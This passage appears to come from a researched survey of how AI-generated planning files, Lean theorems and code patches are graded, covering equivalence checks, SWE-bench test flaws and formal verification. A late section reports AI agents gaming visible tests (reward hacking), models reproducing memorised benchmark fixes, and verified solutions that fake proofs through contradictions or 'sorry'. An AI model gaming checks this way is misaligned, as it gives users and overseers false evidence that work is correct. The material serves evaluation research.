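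Planetarium, the benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, completes the goals before comparing them. It turns the starting state and the goal into graphs, with a node for each object and each fact. Numbered lines from facts to objects distinguish "A is on B" from "B is on A". It then adds to the goal every fact that is true in all goal states reachable from the starting state. Finally, it looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical.

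Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", don't specify which objects to use. For these, Planetarium compares the starting states and the goals separately, so it accepts a tower of any three blocks.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the procedure accepts a file exactly when it describes a problem equivalent to the reference, provided both use the same domain file, which lists the possible actions. A check takes 12 milliseconds on average. However, completing the goals efficiently requires special code for each domain, and the team wrote it for only three: Blocks World, Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and a simplified version of Floor Tile, in which robots paint a floor. *PDDLCoder* (2026) cites this narrow coverage as a limitation of the benchmark.

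Planetarium's best-known results are from 2024 and are now out of date. Of the problem files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% were correct. A planner could therefore solve almost three wrong files for every correct one. Part of the gap arose because language models kept adding object types, which the domain files for Blocks World and Gripper don't use. The models probably did this because many published versions of those files do use types. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this mistake. The best model they tested, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training on the task, reached 34.2%.

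Newer models do much better on at least part of the task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals into PDDL that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. But these models translated only the goals, while Planetarium also requires the objects and the starting state, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

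Rosa and colleagues tested whole problem files and used Planetarium's check where it was available. Files produced with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the older GPT-4.1 mini often passed a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a language-model critic. Agreement with the reference varied more, especially on problems that involve durations or quantities. Those problems fall outside Planetarium's three domains, so they directly compared the objects, facts, goals and quantities to be optimized, allowing only for different names. This comparison doesn't include goal completion and would count the short and long versions of the two-block goal as different, so some of the mismatches may be false rejections.

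### Proving that two theorems are equivalent

Two Lean statements can also look different but have the same meaning. One translation of a theorem might assume that a whole number $n$ is greater than 2, and another that it is at least 3. A grader can show that the two statements are equivalent by assuming each one in turn and proving the other.

Proving each statement from the other is too easy a test of equivalence if any proof is allowed. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, both of which Lean's library already proves. A prover can prove either fact without using the other, so the two count as equivalent. Stronger provers make this problem worse because they can prove more statements this way.

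BEq, short for Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence, therefore limits the proofs it allows. According to *ITPEval* (2026), the original version first runs the command `exact?`, which searches for a known fact that proves the goal. If that fails, a language model proposes proofs from a restricted set of commands.

*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) replaced the language model with a fixed procedure, BEq+, so that the same pair of statements always gets the same verdict. BEq+ first tries `exact?`, but requires the proof to use the other statement. If this fails, it tries to match the other statement's conclusion to the goal and then prove that the assumptions hold. If that also fails, it tries to prove the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate step and finish the proof from there.

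ProofNetVerif contains 3,752 pairs of generated and reference statements, with human verdicts on whether the generated ones are correct. On this set, 98.0% of the statements BEq+ accepted were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct statements.

### Why a failed search proves little

BEq+ rejects a statement when none of the strategies on its short list proves it equivalent to the reference. The two statements may still be equivalent, but the proof may need a kind of step that BEq+ doesn't try, such as constructing a new mathematical object. More computing time doesn't necessarily help. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues built their own search and gave it 8.9 times as much processor time, which added at most three matches among 407 equivalent pairs.

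A solver can prove that two database queries are not equivalent by finding a database on which they give different results. No one can prove this of two true theorems, because each logically implies the other, however unrelated they are.

These false rejections distort scores. Poiroux and colleagues improved GPT-4o's results by having it write 50 translations of each statement, discarding those that Lean rejected and selecting one of the rest. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 45.1% by human judgment but only from 18.5% to 23.4% by BEq+, so the gain measured by BEq+ was about a third of the gain found by human judgment. BEq+ still ranked systems well, and its ranking of 65 combinations of models and methods had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking.

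### False acceptances in BEq+

BEq+ can also accept the wrong statement. Some of its strategies end with powerful commands that may prove the goal from the library alone, and a proof can name the other statement without relying on it. *AIProver* (2026) points out that BEq+ may therefore accept a special case of the reference when the reference is an easy theorem. For this reason, *AIProver* checks whether Lean can prove either statement without the other before accepting a match.

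Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested BEq+ on 100 pairs of statements that were not equivalent, and it accepted 54. These included all 18 pairs made by adding a true claim to a statement, and 13 of the 14 that paired a statement with an unrelated true fact. The researchers chose the pairs to be difficult, so 54% isn't a typical error rate. On 1,303 ordinary pairs from ProofNetVerif, BEq+ accepted 238, 10 of them wrongly.

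Their alternative, SemantEq, allows only certain steps in a proof of one statement from the other. The proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in specified ways. Software then checks whether the finished proof depends on the other statement. SemantEq accepted none of the 100 difficult pairs. On the ordinary pairs, it wrongly accepted none and found 65.6% of the equivalent ones, compared with 61.8% for BEq+.

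The size of that lead depends on the labels. The researchers changed 102 verdicts from equivalent to non-equivalent, 88 of them after rechecking pairs that their own tools had failed to match. With the original labels, the two methods found 51.4% and 48.8%.

Inspecting proofs matters more when a language model writes them. Under one prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid proofs in both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the inspection software rejected all of them. With the best prompt, the language model and the inspection together matched 81.1% of the 407 equivalent pairs, while SemantEq's own search matched 65.4%.

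### Testing a theorem through its consequences

SHADOWBENCH, by Han and colleagues, replaces the single comparison with several smaller ones. For each theorem, experts revise or approve a set of "shadows", simpler statements that follow from the theorem and together imply it. For the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum and a minimum, one shadow could be that the function has a maximum, and another that it has a minimum.

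A generated statement must imply every shadow, and the shadows together must imply the generated statement. A translation that mentions only the maximum fails the first test because it doesn't imply the other shadow. A translation that adds a claim fails the second test, unless that claim follows from the shadows.

Passing both tests is logically equivalent to passing BEq, since either result means that the generated statement and the reference imply each other. The advantage is that most of the proofs are written before grading starts. Lean has already confirmed that the shadows are equivalent to the reference, and the grader inserts the generated statement into prepared proofs instead of searching for new ones. Preparation took about ten minutes per problem, and a language model's first draft of the shadows was complete for 85% of the problems.

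Han and colleagues compared the results of the shadow tests and BEq+ with the judgments of two mathematicians on outputs that compiled. The published rates correspond to 242 outputs, of which 43 were faithful. The shadow tests accepted 40 of these and none of the others, which gives the reported agreement of 98.8%. BEq+ accepted 20 outputs, of which 12 were wrong, and agreed with the mathematicians 80.6% of the time, slightly less than if it had rejected every output. The researchers say BEq+ accepted wrong outputs because it compares only the final theorem, and earlier definitions in the same file can change what that theorem means.

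The three faithful outputs that the shadow tests rejected had supporting definitions with different names or forms from those in the reference. The tests accepted none of the 199 unfaithful outputs, which is a strong result but still compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 1.5%.

The tests can also show whether a wrong statement is too weak or too strong. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, produced 110 outputs that compiled. Twenty passed both tests. Another 20 followed from the intended theorem but didn't imply it, so they were too weak. Five were too strong, and the other 65 failed both tests. Weak statements may have outnumbered strong ones because each output had to include a proof, and a weaker theorem is usually easier to prove.

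The shadow tests made much less difference on ProofNet, a benchmark of shorter undergraduate exercises. Across 16 language models, the share of outputs that passed the tests averaged only 2.1 percentage points below the share that compiled. The tests are most useful for long theorems with several conclusions.

### How the methods compare

The methods make different mistakes partly because their problems differ. Planetarium's planning problems have a finite number of states, so an exact test is possible, at least where someone has written the code for the domain. No procedure can find every equivalence between Lean statements, so some false rejections are unavoidable. ORGEval's false rejections come mainly from the choice of a narrow rule.

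| Method | Wrong outputs that can pass | Right outputs that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| ORGEval | Models that swap quantities with otherwise identical roles | Models with extra variables or rescaled constraints |
| Planetarium | None, relative to the reference | None, if the file follows the domain's conventions |
| BEq+ | Statements that Lean can prove on their own | About half of the correct statements in ProofNetVerif |
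| SHADOWBENCH | None found among 199 | 3 of 43, because of their supporting definitions |

Like answer comparison, all of these methods can fail because the reference itself may be wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements (31.8%) in published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. Shadows contain the same mistakes because they are equivalent to the reference. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference.

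Rosa and colleagues compared outputs with references only to analyse the results, not in their repair loop, because a new request comes without a reference.

As with database queries, a wrong reference does more harm when the comparison is stricter. If whoever wrote the bakery's reference model forgot the cake limit, the reference answer for a four-hour day would still be 12. Answer comparison would accept the correct model, while ORGEval would reject it for having an extra constraint. The same happens when the request leaves a choice open. The owner didn't specify whole cakes, so whoever writes the reference has to decide whether to allow fractions. Both versions return 12 on a four-hour day, but ORGEval will reject the one that differs from the reference.

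## Checking programs with tests

Tests ignore how a program works, so they avoid many of the false rejections that come from comparing it with a reference solution. A test pairs an input with the result that a correct program should return, and any program that returns that result passes. Suppose the bakery's owner asks for a function, `best_profit`, that takes the hours of labour in a day and returns the highest possible profit, with the sales limit and the profits as before. Two tests for it could be:

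```
assert best_profit(4) == 12
assert best_profit(6) == 17
```

Python raises an error if either statement is false. A function that ignores the cake limit passes the four-hour test and fails the six-hour one.

Programmers call a collection of tests a suite. This suite covers two working days, but the request covers every possible day. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 33 studies of how researchers check automated bug fixes in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. They point out that any finite suite samples only part of what a program should do. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on which behaviour the suite samples, whether the expected results are right and whether the tests ran properly.

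### How many tests are enough

If a program is wrong on a share $p$ of all inputs and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes ten tests about 90% of the time, since $0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$, and 300 tests about 5% of the time. If the program is wrong on one input in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 tests to bring the chance of passing them all down to 5%, and needs to know the right result for each. Showing that a program is correct on every input usually takes a proof.

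People choose the inputs in real test suites rather than sampling them at random, and which inputs they choose can matter more than how many, as it did with the bakery's data sets. A single test of a day longer than five hours will expose a missing cake limit that ten thousand tests of shorter days would miss.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a poorly chosen test input. Developers of Django, a framework for building websites, wanted to change how it passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so a correct change has to convert other kinds of password, such as a number, into text first. The developers' test used a text password. AI systems wrote 25 versions without the conversion, and all of them passed; testing more text passwords wouldn't have caught the error.

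People probably tend to forget the same cases when they test a program as when they write it. This is a particular risk when a language model does both because, as Wu and colleagues note, a generated test can be based on the same misreading that produced the faulty program.

### Several attempts at one problem

A language model can write a different program each time it receives the same request, so researchers often collect several. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. To estimate it for Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues generated $n$ programs, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counted the number $c$ that passed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ programs, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these contain only failures. The chance of picking at least one success is therefore

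$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is $1-7/10=0.30$. Of the 252 possible sets of five programs, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is $1-21/252\approx0.92$. A benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

(It is tempting to calculate $1-0.7^5$ instead, which gives 0.83. That formula treats the measured 30% as the model's exact success rate, and on average it gives too low an estimate.)

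The scores of 0.30 and 0.92 describe the same ten programs. The higher score is useful only to someone who can tell which programs pass, as the benchmark's graders can with their tests. An owner who receives five programs and no tests can only pick one at random, and it will pass 30% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested how well a language model could choose among other models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Three language models each attempted every task once. On average, 76.1% of attempts passed, and at least one of the three passed on 84.4% of tasks. The attempt chosen by another language model passed on 78.2% of tasks, which is only about a quarter of the possible gain over the average.

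More attempts also give a weak test suite more chances to accept a wrong program. Suppose a language model never writes a correct program for a certain problem, but 5% of its programs pass the tests. Its pass@1 on that problem is 0.05, and its pass@20 is 0.64. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes such false acceptance as a limit on the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach.

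### HumanEval's larger suites

HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues used, became a standard benchmark for code-writing models. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which had about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. They generated new inputs with language models and automatic mutation, removed those that broke the conditions attached to each problem, and computed the expected results with a reference program.

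The larger suites exposed failures that the original tests had missed. Adding tests cannot raise the score for the same programs, because every program that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one. A lower score is more accurate only if the added tests are fair, which here depends on the reference programs being correct.

### Testing a change to a whole project

Each HumanEval problem requires one short function, while each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, requires a change to an existing project. As Brand and Denain (2025) describe in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the language model receives the project's code from before a developer fixed a problem, along with the issue, which is the written report of that problem. The model has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

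The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen, and the patch has to pass both. Fail-to-pass tests, which come from the developers' own fix, fail on the old code and must pass after the patch. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must continue to do so, which shows that the patch hasn't broken something else.

If `best_profit` ignored the cake limit and someone reported the bug, the six-hour test would be fail-to-pass and the four-hour test would be pass-to-pass. A patch that corrected the results for long days but broke them for short ones would fail.

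OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They marked 38.3% as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). OpenAI kept 500 tasks and released them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, but later audits found that many of these also had faulty tests.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

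SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran the projects' other tests on 877 patches that three AI systems had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of the developers' tests.

A language model then wrote tests to find errors that even the full suites missed. Each test was meant to pass with the developers' fix and fail with the generated patch, or the reverse. At least one test did so for 260 of the patches (29.6%).

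One of those patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. The library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when someone created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The generated patch prevented the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't include such a point.

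A patch that behaves differently can still be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, leaving 51 uncertain. They estimate that these weaknesses together raised reported scores by about 6 percentage points, assuming the inspected patches were typical.

Yu and colleagues looked for weak tests more aggressively. Their system, SWE-ABS, first writes tests for code near the developers' fix that the existing tests never run. It then has a language model write plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests, and adds tests to reject them. A test can run a faulty line without checking what the line does, and covering more code helped only a little. It raised the number of tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch from 190 to 198. Adding tests aimed at the wrong patches raised it to 251.

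The enlarged suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as wrong, but some of their new tests were faulty too. They inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the figures above. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, so the finding doesn't depend on how well the corrections worked.

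Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Tests written for a benchmark can also be weak. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that human experts vetted. An audit in *Veritas* (2026) covered 106 of these tasks and found that, for 36 of them, the tests still gave the reference solution full marks after one block of its changes was removed. Some of the removed blocks may have been unimportant, but a test for a feature should usually fail when part of that feature is missing.

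Language models can't yet fill these gaps reliably. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) grades generated test suites by whether they separate correct patches from incorrect ones. According to Wu and colleagues, the best configuration produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix for 59.3% of tasks. For only 9.2% of tasks, the tests also gave the right verdict on all the other sampled patches. That standard is harsh because one wrong verdict fails a task, and the verdicts counted as right come from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests.

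Sometimes the tests are adequate but an error in the software around them produces the wrong result. In UTBoost, a study that Wu and colleagues review, correcting the program that reads the test results changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

Projects also need more from code than correct behaviour. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers how maintainers judge changes that pass the tests.

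### Tests that demand unstated details

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to confirm that their own fixes worked, and had no reason to allow for different ones. A test can therefore require a detail that isn't in the issue.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for diagrams to show the types written in the code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. A patch that produces correct diagrams but uses another name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

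Other tests check for work that the task description doesn't mention. One set of SymPy tests came from a change that fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them. Language models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a test whose required output looks arbitrary. A date form in Django crashed when someone entered an enormous year, and the only fix requested in the issue was to stop the crash. The test requires the form to return exactly `0-0-0`. Returning what the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

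A small experiment shows how much the choice of tests can affect a score. In *DevIntent* (2026), Haing, Vidra and Setty took 49 problems from the enlarged version of HumanEval, removed some requirements from each description and kept them as hidden tests. For example, the request "Return the unique elements in a list" has a hidden test that requires them in ascending order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 passed 92.7%. Averaged across problems, 54.5% of Claude's passing programs and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test.

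Haing and colleagues count these failures as violations of the developer's intent, but most of them look like false rejections when measured against stated intent. For a function that swaps upper and lower case, one hidden test requires the function to reverse any text that contains no letters, which no reader could have guessed. On 45 of 47 problems, either all of Claude's passing programs failed or none did. This suggests that the outcome depended on whether the natural way to write the function met the hidden requirement.

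A language model can't resolve an ambiguous request by running more tests of its own. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) treat a test suite as an executable version of an informal request. Their mathematical analysis separates what a model can learn by running code, such as how a software library behaves, from what only the person making the request knows, such as which meaning they intended. If the request is ambiguous, some expected loss remains however much feedback the model gets.

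Overly strict tests are harder to detect than weak ones. One wrong patch that passes exposes a weak test, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong, so people tend to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in its own checks, including 24 that rejected correct work and 2 that accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the language model.

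### How many tasks are flawed

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for unrequested functions in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other problems.

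This figure applies only to the sampled tasks. o3 is more likely to fail often on a task that rejects correct patches, so the sample was bound to contain an unusually large share of flawed tasks. The 59.4% represents 82 tasks. If the 362 tasks outside the sample had no flaws, 16% of the full benchmark would be flawed.

Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, had made a lower estimate, that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They identified 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. To reach their estimate, they also had to assume what share of the tasks they didn't inspect were flawed, including tasks that only one or two systems had solved.

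Aggarwal and Hu instead examined all 500 tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. Each model was given the issue and the tests and asked whether some reasonable, correct patch would fail the tests. A task counted as overspecified only if both answered yes. On tasks where earlier evidence indicated the answer, all of them fairly clear cases, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

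| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Tasks examined | Found flawed | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading systems failed | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 117 | 23% |

The audits used different definitions, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests, and they flagged a task if it had even one, even if most programmers would happen to pass that test.

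To check their flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% passed. Most of the passing patches came from five tasks, and in four of those, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a related case. The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests were too strict, but it doesn't show that all the newly accepted patches were correct.

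If they were all correct, each of the 30 leading systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points. Both corrections are probably too large. They partly cancel in the total but apply to different patches, so a system's overall score could be roughly right even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

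### The replacement benchmark

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which clarifies each issue by adding a list of requirements. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done partly with Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

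The audit also found a task with a wrong expected result. The project's "is not one of" operator behaved exactly like "is one of", and its tests recorded this behaviour as correct. The developers fixed this later, but the benchmark still has the old tests, so a correct program fails them.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both could have missed broken tasks.

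The faults were strict tests, requests with missing requirements, weak tests and misleading requests. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public tasks for strict tests alone, but the researchers had no SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure false alarms on that benchmark.

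A score of 80.3% means the best system passed about 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the system must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Some of these passes may be incomplete patches that passed weak tests. Others may come from good guesses about unstated details, or from having seen the answer.

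### Leaked solutions

A model that has seen the answer usually produces a working patch, so the test result may be correct for that patch. But passing is weak evidence of whether the model could solve a new problem, which is what most people want to learn from a benchmark.

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and language models train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For at least some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the developers' fix or specific wording from the task description.

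Leaks make strict tests more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. For one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned this parameter and the approximate version of Django that introduced it. A model that didn't remember the parameter could write an equally good patch and fail the tests.

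Answers can also leak through the files that come with a task. Software projects keep a history of changes, and if the history extends past the date of the issue, it contains the developers' fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the benchmark's original setup left this history visible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE after finding that some models had copied the developers' fixes. This kind of leak is easier to prevent than memorization. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access before each run, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains.

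### Passing the tests without doing the task

When a language model can see the tests, it may write code that satisfies them but doesn't do what the request asks. Such code can pass as many tests as correct code, so researchers have had to design tasks that reveal the difference.

One way to detect cheating is to include a test that no correct program can pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments that used this method with 20,111 AI agents. Each test suite the agents could see contained one wrong expected value. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent whose code passed every test must have broken these rules, because a correct program would have failed the faulty test.

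Another method is to compare a program's results on visible and hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both. The written specification covers everything tested in both suites, and a reference program passes them.

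Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with one of over 25,000 lines.

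Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but it includes honest failure. Making features work together is harder than building each one alone, so an agent could try its best and still do much worse on the hidden tests. The researchers did find some deliberate shortcuts, but the 43 to 48 points measure how far a visible score can overstate what the program does, not how often agents game the tests.

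When a model repeatedly revises code against visible tests, those tests can overstate the code's correctness even more. Wu and colleagues review an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o worked on 449 repair tasks using automatically generated tests. Of the first patches that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests. After the models revised their patches using results from the generated tests, the rates rose to 25.5% and 35.9%.

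Revision still produced some correct patches. Across both models, it increased the number of patches that passed the visible tests by 44, and 17 of these passed the withheld tests too. Someone with only the visible results couldn't tell the other 27 from those 17. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but tests used to revise a patch can't also be independent evidence that it works.

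## Checking programs against a formal specification

A proof can cover every possible input, including the ones that nobody thought to test, but it needs a precise claim to prove. For a program, that claim is a formal specification, a statement of what the program must do in a language that a machine can process. It usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program has to handle, and the postcondition describes how the result must relate to the input. For a program $C$ with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, express the claim in a form equivalent to

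$$\text{for every input } x:\quad P(x)\ \Rightarrow\ Q(x, C(x)).$$

If an input doesn't meet the precondition, the program may return anything.

### How a verifier covers every input

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, the software that checks a program against its specification. This Dafny program works out the profit on $n$ loaves by adding 2 for each one:

```
method LoafProfit(n: int) returns (p: int)
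  requires n >= 0
  ensures p == 2 * n
{
  var i := 0;
  p := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant p == 2 * i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    p := p + 2;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, facts that must be true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. They have no effect when the program runs and are there only to help the verifier.

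Dafny can't try every value of $n$, so it checks the loop in three steps. Before the first round, `i` and `p` are both 0, so the invariants hold. If they hold at the start of a round, they also hold at the end, because `i` goes up by 1 and `p` by 2. When the loop stops, `i` is neither below `n` nor above it, so it equals `n`, and `p` must be `2 * n`. The argument is the same however large `n` is. Dafny also checks that the loop eventually stops.

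Dafny checks each step by turning it into a logical formula and passing the formula to an automatic solver. Verus does the same for programs written in Rust. In Lean, whoever writes the program also has to supply the proof.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the request is to sort a list of numbers, smallest first. An obvious postcondition is that the result `r` is in order:

```
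ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is valid for every input. Requiring the result to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the program could return a list of zeros. The result has to be a rearrangement of the input `s`, with every number appearing as often as it did before:

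```
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset counts repeated items but ignores their order. With both lines in place, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable result (for 2, 1, 2, it is 1, 2, 2), so any program that verifies will sort correctly.

The proof is then complete, but the specification may still not match the request. If the owner had asked for the largest number first, the verified program would be wrong on almost every list.

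A bad precondition can also make a proof worthless. If it allows only empty lists, the program that returns nothing verifies even against the full postcondition. Nair and colleagues deliberately built a specification with this kind of fault. In their tests, its postcondition accepted every correct result and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs the program needed to handle. The example shows that postcondition scores can miss this fault, but it doesn't measure how often language models make it.

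Some published benchmarks contain weak specifications. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an earlier benchmark, VeriCoding. The task is to find the length of the longest increasing sequence that you can get by deleting numbers from a list. The Dafny and Verus specifications only require an answer between 0 and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean specification requires the right length, which makes the task much harder in Lean.

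### AlgoVeri's 77 algorithms

AlgoVeri is designed to remove this kind of mismatch. It has 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting methods and ways to find routes through a network, with equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Experts wrote and reviewed the specifications. For some of the hardest tasks, they also proved in Lean that no part of the specification contradicts itself and that removing any part would allow unwanted behaviour.

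A language model receives the description and the specification, writes the program and the proof, and repeatedly tries to fix any errors the verifier reports. Once a solution verifies, another language model checks whether it implements the algorithm in the description. The table shows how many of the 77 solutions verified and how many of those passed this semantic check.

| Language model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
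|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 15 repairs | 43, then 31 | 20, then 19 | 7, then 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, up to 8 repairs | 38, then 33 | 11, then 9 | 18, then 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten tries with up to 15 repairs each | 34, then 22 | 10, then 8 | 20, then 11 |

These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones are much better at formal proof. The rows are also hard to compare because the number of attempts differs. Within each row, Dafny had the most verified solutions. Dafny's solver does much of the proof automatically, while Verus programs must handle memory and fixed-size numbers, and Lean needs explicit proofs.

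Zhao, Yang and colleagues describe two reasons why verified solutions failed the semantic check. Some had no real proof because they made the verifier assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, or used Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Others had a valid proof of a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, bubble sort and quicksort satisfy the same sorting specification, so bubble sort can pass verification even when the task asks for quicksort, which is usually far faster on long lists.

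The semantic check can be too strict for ordinary use. Most people who want a sorted list would prefer to call a built-in sorting function, but the check's instructions forbid this because the benchmark tests whether a model can build and verify an algorithm from scratch.

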